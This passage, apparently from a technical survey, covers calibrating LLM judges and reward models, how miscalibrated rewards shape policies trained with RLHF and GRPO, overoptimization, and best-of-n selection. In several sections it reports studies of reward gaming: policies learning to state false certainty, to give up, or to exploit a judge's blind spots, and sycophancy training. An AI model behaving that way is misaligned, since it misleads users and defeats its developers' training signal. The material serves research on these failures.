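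The accuracy theorem in *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* generalizes this calculation:

gain in accuracy ≥ (average of |2p − 1|, counting unchanged verdicts as 0) − (allowance for remaining calibration error)

Here p is the corrected probability. The groups must include the cases where the judge originally chose the first answer and those where it chose the second. Accuracy is then guaranteed to rise if the new verdicts are confident enough to outweigh the remaining calibration error. A correction that reverses many verdicts with probabilities of 51% may not raise accuracy.

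In the experiment, accuracy rose by 4.6 points on average, with the largest gain on RewardBench, from 86% to 93%. Multicalibration doesn't account for all of this gain. The judge's accuracy was also about a point higher after temperature scaling. Changing the temperature can't affect accuracy by itself, so the handling of ties or some other step probably contributed. CaLLM also learns from the answers, which makes it partly a small reward model trained on the same dataset it is tested on. It may have learned what preferred answers look like in RewardBench, which might not help elsewhere.

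### Carrying a correction to a new task

Afrin and Shihab tested whether a correction fitted on one kind of task works on another. They had 13 judges state the probability that each answer was correct, across eight kinds of task. For each judge, they fitted corrections on 24 labelled answers from one task and applied them to 24 answers from another. Including a second set of answers from a different model, they tested 1,176 transfers. They called a transfer harmful if it made the judge's Brier score worse than it was without correction.

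The table covers the 448 main transfers, which used eight small open judges. The last two rows show corrections fitted on 16 labels from the new task.

| Correction | Labels from | Change in Brier score | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | One other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | One other task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling | One other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | All other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
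| Platt scaling | New task | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | New task | −0.171 | 9% |

Platt scaling transfers badly to new tasks because its added constant, which temperature scaling lacks, can encode the share of correct answers in the original task. In a fifth of the fits, the multiplier a fell almost to zero, so every answer got nearly the same probability regardless of the judge's output. If 80% of answers were correct in the original task and 40% are in the new one, that probability is about 40 points too high.

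The improvements look large partly because the uncorrected probabilities were poor. Their average Brier score was 0.414, worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always reporting 50%. The best correction lowered the average to about 0.243, so it may have done little more than move these judges' probabilities towards 50%. Correction is riskier for better judges. For four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on another task did harm in 55% of transfers.

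Comparing the share of correct answers in the two tasks would have given a developer little help in spotting bad transfers. The correlation between this accuracy gap and how much Platt scaling helped or hurt was only 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. On the second set of answers, it was 0.09.

A gap of zero doesn't guarantee that a judge's probabilities are accurate. Suppose a judge gives half the answers 75% and the other half 25%, and both figures are accurate on the original task. On a new task, the answers given 75% are correct only 25% of the time, and those given 25% are correct 75% of the time. Half of the answers are correct on each task, but every probability on the new task is wrong by 50 percentage points.

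Unlabelled answers from the new task can't show whether a correction transfers either, because they would look the same whether the judge's probabilities were accurate or reversed. Afrin and Shihab also built a statistical test that rejects a transferred correction only when its calibration error must be too large. With 1,024 labels from each task, the test rejected 13% of the bad corrections. With 16 it rejected none, and those 16 labels are more useful for fitting a new temperature.

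Any threshold applied to the probabilities also needs to be checked again after a correction. In one test, a system accepted answers with a probability of at least 50% and received a fixed penalty for each one it left undecided. Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks pushed many scores below the threshold, so the share of answers it accepted fell from 74% to 37% and the average penalty rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

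### Passing uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge or a person

A developer may not need an accurate probability for every verdict if the doubtful ones can be set aside. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, accept a verdict only if the judge's confidence in it reaches a threshold, and choose the threshold so that accepted verdicts agree with people at a guaranteed rate.

Developers start with a very high threshold and lower it in steps. At each step, they count the errors among the labelled verdicts that pass and calculate an upper limit on the true error rate, allowing for sampling error. They keep the last threshold reached before this limit exceeds the target. Suppose the target is 10% and 200 labelled verdicts pass. With 14 errors, the observed rate is 7% and the upper limit is just under 10%, so the threshold is acceptable. A 15th error would push the limit above 10%.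 If many developers followed this procedure, each with fresh labels, at least 90% of them would choose a threshold that meets the target.

Verdicts with confidence below the threshold go to a stronger judge with its own threshold, and any that remain can go to a person. On Chatbot Arena, with 500 labels and a target of 85% agreement, a chain of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 accepted 63% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random trials. GPT-4 supplied only 17.5% of the accepted verdicts. Simply accepting GPT-4's verdicts whenever its confidence was at least 85% almost never met the target.

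The chain also tended to abstain on pairs that people disagree about. In a sample with several human labels per pair, an average of 82% of annotators sided with the majority on the pairs where it abstained, compared with 90% on the pairs it judged.

Badshah and colleagues use a looser rule from conformal prediction, a family of methods that use labelled examples to turn any confidence score into a guarantee. With a 10% target, each correct accepted verdict adds 0.1 points, each error subtracts 0.9, and the total must be at least 1. This allows 19 errors in 200 accepted verdicts, so the judge can accept more verdicts. The guarantee is weaker because it holds on average over possible sets of labels, so an individual developer's error rate may be somewhat above 10%. At this target, a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge accepted 94% of verdicts on RewardBench and 54% on MT-Bench. A 7-billion-parameter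 Qwen judge accepted only 25% on MT-Bench.

Temperature scaling changes the confidence threshold's value but not which verdicts pass it. A judge can accept more verdicts at the same error rate only if its confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones better. Averaging its confidence over answer orders usually achieves this.

The threshold method stops working well when the judge picks one answer from many, because higher confidence no longer reliably means fewer errors. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested judges on sets of ten answers, with a target of 81% agreement with the human choice. A single threshold met the target in only 48% to 79% of trials, depending on the judge, the dataset and the confidence measure. They then added a step that cuts the ten answers to a shortlist containing the human choice at least 90% of the time.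 A second threshold accepts the judge's pick from the shortlist only when it is at least 90% reliable, which gives the 81% target (0.9 × 0.9). This version met the target in more than 90% of trials. Its guarantee assumes that the shortlist is no less reliable on accepted cases than on all cases.

All these guarantees hold only if the labelled cases and the later ones come from the same distribution. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this condition by calibrating on answers from some language models and testing on answers from others, and the method still met its targets in more than 90% of trials. But the prompts came from the same website, so this was a much smaller change than moving from summaries to code, for example.

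### When to refit

Correcting a judge's probabilities for a new kind of task requires new labels, even if the judge is unchanged. A few dozen labels are enough to fit a temperature. Setting a threshold with a guarantee takes several hundred, and a group-by-group correction like CaLLM takes thousands.

A correction can also become out of date when the policy changes, because a judge's accuracy depends on which model wrote the answers. A correction fitted at the start of reinforcement learning may therefore no longer work by the end.

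Any change to the judge, including further training, a new prompt or a different way of reading its confidence, has the same effect. When Afrin and Shihab reworded their prompt, the share of unreadable replies varied from 2% to 11%. Temperature scaling still helped with every wording, but they refitted it each time.

Between refits, a developer can label a small random sample of recent verdicts and compare the judge's average confidence with its accuracy. The calibration error, measured without bins, can't be smaller than the gap between the two. With 100 labels and an accuracy of about 75%, chance typically produces a gap of about 4 points, so a gap of 10 points is a good reason to refit. A small gap is weaker evidence of good calibration, because opposite errors cancel out, as they did for the judge that favoured its own family.

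## What a miscalibrated reward does to the policy trained on it

The harm a miscalibrated reward does to the policy depends on the kind of error. If a reward model exaggerates every score gap by the same factor, this has the same effect as weakening the penalty for diverging from the reference model, and a developer can compensate by strengthening the penalty. If it overrates some answers to a prompt relative to others, such as those that state high confidence, the policy learns to write more answers of that kind, and no penalty setting corrects this. A reward model can also start out accurate and become less so, because training changes the answers it has to score.

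### The policy that RLHF aims for

RLHF maximizes the average reward minus β times the distance from the reference model. For one prompt, let r(y) be the reward for answer y, π(y) the policy's probability of writing that answer, and π_ref(y) the reference model's probability. The quantity to maximize is

sum over all answers of π(y) × [r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

The best policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

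where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the first expression, which becomes

β ln Z − β × (distance between π and π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so no policy does better than π*.

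The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this result as tilting the reference policy towards answers with high rewards. A small β tilts it strongly, while a large β keeps the policy's answers close to the kind the reward model learned from. Real training only approximates π*, since algorithms such as PPO move towards it in small steps and may stop well short.

Suppose the reference model writes answers A and B equally often, and 70% of raters prefer A. An accurate Bradley–Terry reward model scores A 0.85 higher than B. An overconfident one that predicts that 90% of raters prefer A scores it 2.20 higher. The table shows how often the best policy writes A.

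| β | Accurate reward (70%) | Overconfident reward (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 75% |
| 1 | 70% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

At β = 1, the policy's probabilities match the reward model's, so the overconfidence carries over into its behaviour. At β = 0.1, the policy writes A almost every time under either reward. When the penalty is very weak, an exaggerated gap between two answers' scores hardly matters as long as the better answer scores higher.

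### Exaggeration that a stronger penalty can undo

The overconfident gap in this example is 2.6 times the accurate one. If the reward model exaggerated every gap by that factor, the developer could raise β from 1 to 2.6 and get exactly the policy that an accurate reward gives at β = 1, because r and β enter the formula only as the ratio r/β. Dividing all the scores by a temperature of 2.6 would have the same effect. A developer who chooses β by testing the resulting policies on people therefore corrects a uniform exaggeration without measuring it.

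Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained small reward models on labels from a large one. They always marked the answer with the higher score as preferred, even when the scores were close, which left the small models miscalibrated. They rescaled the small models' scores only after the experiments. They judged that the delay probably made no difference to reinforcement learning, because most runs used no KL penalty and their optimizer, Adam, adjusts its step size to the scale of the loss.

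Exaggeration that varies between prompts is harder to correct. Suppose raters split 70 to 30 on two prompts, and the reward model predicts 90% on the first and an accurate 70% on the second. At β = 1, the policy writes the better answer 90% of the time on the first prompt and 70% on the second. Raising β to 2.6 lowers these shares to 70% and 58%. The first share now matches the raters' split, but the second is too low.

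The worst case is an error that differs between answers to the same prompt. Suppose a correct but hesitant answer deserves a score of 1 and a confident wrong answer deserves 0, but the reward model adds 1.5 for confidence. If the policy starts out equally likely to write either answer, the optimal policy under this reward writes the correct one 38% of the time at β = 1, 27% at β = 0.5 and less than 1% at β = 0.1. An accurate reward would give 73% at β = 1. A stronger penalty (larger β) limits the damage by moving the policy back towards 50%, but it can't make the correct answer the more likely one.

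Training methods differ in how much they depend on the size of the reward. *DDO-RM* (2026) introduces a method that uses reward values to adjust the policy's probabilities across a set of candidate answers. The paper warns that this makes the method more sensitive to reward calibration than a method that uses only which of two answers was preferred.

### What GRPO's normalization cancels

GRPO usually turns each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that this removes any error that changes every reward r in a group to a × r + b, with a positive. The average becomes a × average + b and the standard deviation is multiplied by a, so a and b cancel and the advantages stay the same. *ViRA* (2026) points out that a and b can differ from prompt to prompt. *SetGRPO* (2026) checked this on saved groups of answers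 and found no change in the advantages beyond numerical tolerance.

GRPO therefore removes the exaggeration that varies between prompts, which no choice of β could fix. The table compares GRPO with training that keeps rewards on their original scale.

| Error in the scores | Original scale | GRPO with division |
|---|---|---|
| Constant added to all answers to a prompt | Cancels | Cancels |
| One factor for all prompts | Same as a smaller β | Cancels |
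| Different factor for each prompt | Remains | Cancels |
| Bonus for some answers to a prompt | Remains | Remains |

The division also removes accurate information about how much better one answer is. With two answers per prompt, the advantages depend only on which answer scored higher, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes. Rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 produce the same advantages as 0.99 and 0.01, so a judge's justified uncertainty has no effect on the size of the update. In a larger group, a tiny deduction can be penalized more than a wrong answer. *ViRA* gives the case of 12 answers with equal rewards except for a tiny deduction on one of them. That answer gets an advantage of −3.32, however small the deduction, while a wrong answer in a group where half the answers are correct gets only −1.

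Calibration errors cancel exactly only when they are linear in the reward. Doubling a reward model's raw scores has no effect under GRPO, but doubling the log-odds does if the reward is a probability. Suppose three answers have a 50%, 70% and 90% chance of being correct. A judge that doubles the log-odds reports 50%, 84% and 99%. The accurate probabilities give advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and the overconfident ones give −1.36, 0.33 and 1.03. The order is unchanged, but training now reinforces the middle answer, which it would not have done with accurate probabilities.

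*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) analyses how one badly mis-scored answer can distort the advantages of every answer in its group. Suppose four of eight answers deserve a score of 1 and four deserve 0, which gives advantages of 1 and −1. If the reward model scores one of the wrong answers 10, that answer's advantage becomes 2.62, while the correct answers get −0.24 and the other wrong answers get −0.56. Training then makes the correct answers less likely. A reward that is a probability limits this damage because it can't exceed 1.

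The division also changes how much each prompt counts. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies a bias towards very easy and very hard questions. For a right-or-wrong reward, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that a small improvement on a prompt is weighted by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the policy's success rate on that prompt. The weight is 2 at a success rate of 50%, 3.3 at 10% and 10 at 1%. If the judge is least reliable on hard problems, the division therefore gives extra weight to its least reliable scores.

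A developer with a well calibrated judge has good reason to drop the division. Dividing also biases the training of judges themselves. According to *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025), if the developer subtracts the average reward without dividing, and measures the KL penalty in the usual direction, the objective is much like that of ordinary RLHF. The formula for π* then applies again, so the developer has to choose β to suit the scale of the rewards.

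### Reward models that favour stated confidence

None of these adjustments removes a bonus for confidence, and Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found such a bonus in real reward models in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer in pairs from RewardBench. High scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores were from 0 to 3. They also added an instruction explaining the scale.

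In one comparison, both answers were identical except for the confidence score. The reward model ArmoRM-Llama3-8B and the DPO-trained model Tulu-2-DPO-7B, which can also score answers, consistently preferred the high-confidence version, whether raters had chosen or rejected the answer. When the rejected answer had a high confidence score and the chosen answer a low one, the models picked the rejected answer far more often than they had without confidence scores.

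It makes sense for a reward model to prefer high confidence when an answer is good. If it also prefers high confidence when the answer is bad, the policy can earn extra reward on every prompt by always claiming to be certain. The test attached random confidence scores to finished answers, so it provides little evidence about how a reward model responds to hedging or emphatic prose.

Leng and colleagues then tested whether a policy picks up the bias in training. They trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with PPO on 20,480 prompts. In one version, no prompts asked for a confidence score. In another, 25% of the single-turn prompts asked for one, and the ordinary reward model scored the answer and the stated confidence together.

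They also tried two fixes, neither of which needs correctness labels. PPO-M gives the reward model further training before PPO begins, with the loss

−ln σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − ln σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

where R(chosen, high) is the score of the chosen answer with high confidence attached. This teaches the reward model to favour high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones.

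PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence from the answer, scores what remains, and adjusts that score:

reward = score + 2 × (score − running average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Confidence runs from 0 to 1. An answer that scores one point above the running average of recent scores gains a point if its confidence is 1 and loses a point if its confidence is 0. The adjustment reverses for an answer that scores one point below the average.

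The table averages results over six question sets, including mathematics, science and common sense. The models answered directly, without reasoning. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE for stated confidence.

| Training | Llama3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 51.5%, 0.426 | 55.2%, 0.396 |
| PPO, no confidence prompts | 54.1%, 0.411 | 55.7%, 0.401 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 53.8%, 0.459 | 55.4%, 0.411 |
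| PPO-M | 54.4%, 0.375 | 55.7%, 0.327 |
| PPO-C | 53.6%, 0.334 | 55.1%, 0.353 |

PPO without confidence prompts barely changed calibration in these averages. That fits the proposed cause, since a reward model can't favour high confidence scores if the answers don't include any. With confidence prompts, ECE rose for both models. Adding accuracy and ECE gives the Llama model an average stated confidence of about 94% before RLHF and 99.7% afterwards. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, its stated confidence was 100% and its accuracy was 10%.

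Both fixes lowered ECE with almost no loss of accuracy, but the policies remained badly overconfident. On GSM8K without reasoning, the stated confidence of the Llama model trained with PPO-C was still about 91%. The fixes also did more to lower confidence than to make it informative. Without reasoning, the Llama model's average AUROC was 0.545 after ordinary PPO, 0.556 after PPO-M and 0.542 after PPO-C. The results were better when the models reasoned before answering. In that setting, PPO-M raised Mistral's AUROC from 0.523 to 0.597 on GSM8K and from 0.579 to 0.658 on SciQ, a set of science questions.

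The form of the rewards helps explain why the policies stayed overconfident. PPO-C's adjustment is linear in the stated confidence, so the best report is either 0 or 1, depending on whether the expected score is above average. An answer with zero confidence also earns the running average, whatever its quality. A policy could use this to avoid the penalty for bad answers, much like the models that learned to give up under a badly weighted Brier reward. Accuracy did not collapse here, perhaps because most prompts didn't ask for a confidence score.

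The fixes did not noticeably harm general chat ability. The Llama model scored 7.34 on MT-Bench before RLHF, 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. A version of the PPO-M loss also worked with DPO. For Mistral with direct answers, it lowered ECE from 0.177 to 0.051 on CommonsenseQA and from 0.291 to 0.104 on TruthfulQA. Some of that gain came from further training on the same data, which lowered ECE to 0.116 and 0.212 without the confidence terms.

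### Rewarding agreement with false claims

A reward can also encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tested whether sycophancy damages calibration by training Qwen3-8B with GRPO. The reward was 1 for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging, plus a bonus of up to 0.5 for words that expressed certainty.

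After 750 training steps, the model answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Its ECE, measured from token probabilities, was 0.103 (95% interval 0.082 to 0.135), compared with 0.097 (0.075 to 0.126) before training. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.38) and is far smaller than the collapse described in the paper's title.

The result doesn't show that sycophancy is harmless, because the test questions contained no planted opinions. They measured only whether the damage spread to ordinary questions. The reward also favoured certain-sounding text, while the test used token probabilities. Training may have been too weak as well, since Qwen3-8B corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts before training.

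Sahoo also argues that the sycophantic model keeps some calibration error after correction, but the results give little reason to blame sycophancy. After a correction fitted on 200 questions, the sycophantic model had an ECE of 0.042 on the other 800, compared with 0.037 for a model trained on correct trivia answers. The original model, given the same correction, had a higher ECE of 0.060.

### How Constitutional AI limited overconfident labels

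Developers can also keep overconfidence from reaching the policy by limiting the labels that the reward model learns from. *Constitutional AI* (2022), an Anthropic method for training a harmless assistant, took its harmlessness labels from a language model that compared two answers against a written principle, such as choosing the response a wise and ethical person would give. The researchers used the model's probabilities for answers "A" and "B" as soft labels for 182,831 comparisons. They then trained a preference model on these and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

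When the labelling model answered directly, its probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, and soft labels worked much better than labels of 0 and 1. When it reasoned first, it usually chose one answer in its text, and the probabilities moved close to 0 or 1. Policies trained on those labels gave more extreme responses.

The researchers responded by clamping the probabilities. A range of 20% to 80% helped slightly and a range of 40% to 60% helped more, so they used the narrower one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 99% corresponds to a score gap of 4.6, while a label of 60% corresponds to only 0.41. If nearly all the original probabilities were extreme, clamping changed them to 40% or 60%, which is label smoothing with ε = 0.4.

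Unlike raising β, clamping shrinks the score gaps for harmlessness but not those for helpfulness, so it also changes the balance between the two. This may partly explain why the policies became less extreme. The clamped labels were probably underconfident, since a labelling model that is right 80% of the time should assign its choices more than 60% probability. The researchers judged the improvement from the policies' behaviour and give no figures for it, so the case for this particular range is weak. Sampling the reasoning several times and using the vote share would have kept more information about which comparisons were close, but it would have taken more compute.

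Even with clamping, policies trained for too long became overly harsh or, in most answers to hostile prompts, added stock phrases telling users that they were valued and cared for. Presumably the preference model scored these phrases higher than people did.

### Overoptimization

When a policy is optimized past some point, its reward keeps rising while its true quality falls. Gao and colleagues measured this overoptimization in 2022, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimized a policy against each one, and scored the policy's answers with the large model.

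The large model's score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the score under reinforcement learning followed

true score = d × (a − b ln d)

where a and b are fitted constants. The score peaks when ln d = a/b − 1. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their policies could move further before quality declined. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance.

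Random error in the reward explains only part of this. Suppose the reward equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then only 1 point better on average, because high scores come partly from favorable noise. The reward overstates how far high-scoring answers are above average, but by a constant factor, so true quality still rises with the score on average. Gao and colleagues concluded from the decline that their reward models must have had other kinds of error too.

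In their experiments, a KL penalty made training settle closer to the initial policy, but true quality at any given distance was the same as without the penalty. The effect resembled stopping early. They cautioned that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy should move for a given amount of preference data. In their model, the possible gain in true quality is at most about

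σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality among answers, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If pM is 1,000, the limit is 3.7σ, and allowing a divergence above 6.9 does not raise it. With a thousand times as many comparisons, the useful divergence doubles to 13.8 and the limit rises to 5.3σ, an increase of only 41%.

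The derivation unrealistically assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others. But the predicted shape still explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments. In these experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the rater, and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The limit applies to any method of fitting a reward model, so better calibration alone can't make up for a shortage of data.

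### Why a frozen reward model fits less well over time

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains overoptimization as a change in the answers that the reward model scores. A reward model can't represent human preferences perfectly, so training finds the best approximation for the answers in its data, which usually come from the initial policy. Once the policy writes different answers, a different approximation would be better.

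Suppose raters prefer longer summaries up to 60 words and dislike anything longer. If the initial policy writes only short summaries, a simple reward model trained on those summaries learns that longer is better, and it can be well calibrated on them. Reinforcement learning then lengthens the summaries past 60 words, and the reward model confidently scores the worse ones higher. More comparisons of short summaries wouldn't help, because the reward model already fits those.

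Collecting new labels on the latest policy's answers, as Bai and colleagues did about once a week, addresses the problem directly but costs money and time. Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old labels and give each pair a weight:

weight = (current policy's probability of both answers) / (initial policy's probability of both answers)

If the current policy is three times as likely to write one answer and half as likely to write the other, the pair gets a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. These weights fit the retrained reward model more closely to the kind of answers the policy now writes. The reward model was retrained after every 100,000 samples, and each time the latest policy also became the new reference model for the KL penalty.

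On a summarization task, the researchers measured how often a larger reward model rated the policy's summary above a reference summary. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, this win rate was 62.9% with ordinary PPO and 73.6% with three rounds of their method. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rates were 80.5% and 89.6%. The gains on a chatbot task were about 3 percentage points. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and the final judgments, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

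Much of the improvement came from the new reference model. In a single-run comparison, PPO had a win rate of 59.6%. Switching to the new reference model while keeping the old reward model raised it to 67.5%, and adding the retrained reward model raised it to 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three. The weighting was also very mild, because raw weights vary enormously between long answers and the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a ratio of e^100 into about 1.1.

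The experiments measured win rates and how often the reward model ranked answers correctly, not calibration. Weighting the old data should in principle improve calibration on the current policy's answers, because it applies the ordinary log loss to a distribution closer to that of those answers. But the reward model can't learn from weighting about answers unlike any in the old data.

### Calibration measured while the policy trains

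Agnihotri and Kapoor also tested whether better calibration on the policy's own answers produces a better policy. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps, with 32 prompts and 8 answers per prompt at each step. They used GRPO without the division, so the judge's probabilities kept their original scale.

Their judge is a language model with about 26 billion parameters and a trained output layer that gives the probability that an answer is correct. As a comparison judge, they used the token probabilities of the model it was built on, with the same prompt. They averaged each judge's probabilities over the two orders of the options, corrected both judges with Platt scaling on the same 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, and then kept both frozen.

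On the policy's training answers, the trained judge had about half the ECE of the token-probability judge (0.074 against 0.141) and a lower Brier score (0.077 against 0.106). The table shows the policy's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, after training with each reward.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Token-probability judge | 75.5% |
| Trained judge | 76.8% |
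| Answer key | 76.9% |

Halving the calibration error made little visible difference to the policy. The policies trained on the two judges' rewards differed by 1.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1, so it is unclear whether there is a real difference. Each reward had only one training run, and two evaluations of the same saved policy differed by about one percentage point.

One explanation is that GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Both judges were underconfident on these answers. The trained judge's average probability was 4 to 6 percentage points below the true accuracy, and the token-probability judge's was 9 to 13 points below. These gaps account for most of each judge's ECE, but the subtraction cancels them to the extent that they are the same for all answers to a prompt. Ranking matters more, and the judges were closer on it, with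 AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.943. Also, 57% of the groups contained only right or only wrong answers, which left the judges little to distinguish.

A separate run used 1,758 hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved in at most three of eight attempts. The trained judge became overconfident in this run, with an average probability of 28% against a true accuracy of 17%. The judge's reward also included partial credit for the steps before the first error. After 50 steps, the policy reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for a policy trained on the answer key, and the difference is again within the noise.

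Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this apparent shortfall to the overconfidence and suggest recalibrating on about a hundred hard answers. But lowering every probability by the same 11 points would leave the advantages unchanged. The narrow margin between the rewards for right and wrong answers may matter more. Correct answers received 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, a margin of 0.32, compared with 1 under the answer key. Recalibration would help the policy only if it widened that margin, and it couldn't put misranked answers in the right order.

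The judge's calibration also varied between subjects on a fixed test set. When it gave an answer more than a 90% chance of being correct, it was right 87% to 94% of the time on mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following, but only 74% of the time on programming. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a judge can't find every hidden bug by reading code without running it. A policy trained on several subjects at once could therefore earn too much reward for plausible but faulty programs.

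The judge stayed calibrated during the main run, but that run covered only 25,600 answers, and Bai and colleagues' two preference models began to diverge after about six times as many. Agnihotri and Kapoor's company also built the trained judge. Their policy was far smaller than the judge, and a policy better able to exploit the judge's errors might give a different result. Their monitoring method is still easy to copy, because a developer who has reference answers for even a few of the training prompts can log the judge's probabilities against them at every step and see when they start to disagree.

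## Choosing the best of several answers with a miscalibrated judge

In best-of-n sampling, a developer samples n answers to a prompt and keeps the one the judge scores highest. This choice depends only on the order of the scores, so a judge whose probabilities are all too extreme picks the same answer as a calibrated one. Calibration matters when the developer then decides whether to trust the winner, keep sampling or give no answer. Even a judge that is calibrated on randomly chosen answers can be badly overconfident about the winners.

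### What calibration can't change

Suppose a judge gives three answers probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60. Temperature scaling with a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.81, 0.75 and 0.55, and the first answer still scores highest. Any strictly increasing correction keeps the same answer on top if it is applied to all the scores for one prompt, even if other prompts get a different correction. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats calibration as unnecessary for ranking answers.

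CaLLM and averaging over answer orders can still change which answer is chosen. Histogram binning can create ties or reverse the order of two scores.

Weighted voting also depends on calibration, because it adds scores. *Critique to Verify* (2025) trains a verifier with reinforcement learning and scores each solution by the share of the verifier's written critiques that call it correct. It then adds the scores of all solutions with the same final answer, plus a constant for each solution. Suppose, ignoring the constant, that three solutions ending in "12" score 0.4 each and one ending in "15" scores 0.9. Then "12" wins by 1.2 to 0.9. If the log-odds of every score doubled, the scores would become 0.31 and 0.99, and "15" would win by 0.99 to 0.92.

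### A calibrated judge with overconfident winners

Suppose half the prompts are so easy that every answer is right, and half are so hard that every answer is wrong. The judge gives a score of 0.8 to 80% of the answers on easy prompts and 20% of the answers on hard prompts, and a score of 0.2 to the rest. The judge is perfectly calibrated across all answers, because 80% of those scored 0.8 are right and 20% of those scored 0.2 are right.

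With best-of-8, the winner scores 0.8 on almost every easy prompt. It also scores 0.8 on 83% of hard prompts, because all eight answers score 0.2 only 17% of the time (0.8⁸). So winners that score 0.8 are right only 1 / (1 + 0.83) = 55% of the time.

| Answers sampled | Hard prompts with a winner scored 0.8 | Winners scored 0.8 that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 36% | 73% |
| 4 | 59% | 63% |
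| 8 | 83% | 55% |
| 16 | 97% | 51% |

Overall accuracy stays at 50% however many answers the developer samples, because no prompt has both right and wrong answers. Yet the judge's AUROC over all answers is 0.80. A developer who wants to know how well a judge will choose among answers should measure AUROC within each prompt. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found a smaller gap of this kind on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. A language model's scores for proposed fixes had an AUROC of 0.79 across all issues but 0.75 within an issue.

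Noise in the scores produces a similar overestimate, known as the winner's curse or optimizer's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for it when scores and errors are normally distributed:

average overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here h² is the share of the variation in scores that reflects true quality, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and κ is the expected highest value among n standard normal draws. If half the variation is noise and σ is 1, the best of 8 answers scores 0.71 too high on average, and the best of 64 scores about 1.2 too high. Multiplying every score's distance from the average by h² removes the overstatement without changing which answer scores highest.

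For the winning answer's score to be calibrated, the judge must meet a stronger condition than ordinary calibration. Each score must equal the probability that its answer is right, given the prompt and all the rival scores. Because the scores determine which answer wins, the winner's score is then calibrated too. If the policy samples answers independently and the judge scores each one separately, it is enough for the judge to be calibrated on each prompt individually.

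In the worked example, the other answers' scores indicate which kind of prompt the judge is scoring. If five of the eight answers score 0.8, the winner has a 94% chance of being right. With four, the chance is 50%, and with three it is 6%. A developer who accepted the winner only when at least five answers scored 0.8 would answer 48% of prompts and be right on 99% of those. One who accepted every winner that scored 0.8 would answer 92% of prompts but be right on only 55% of those.

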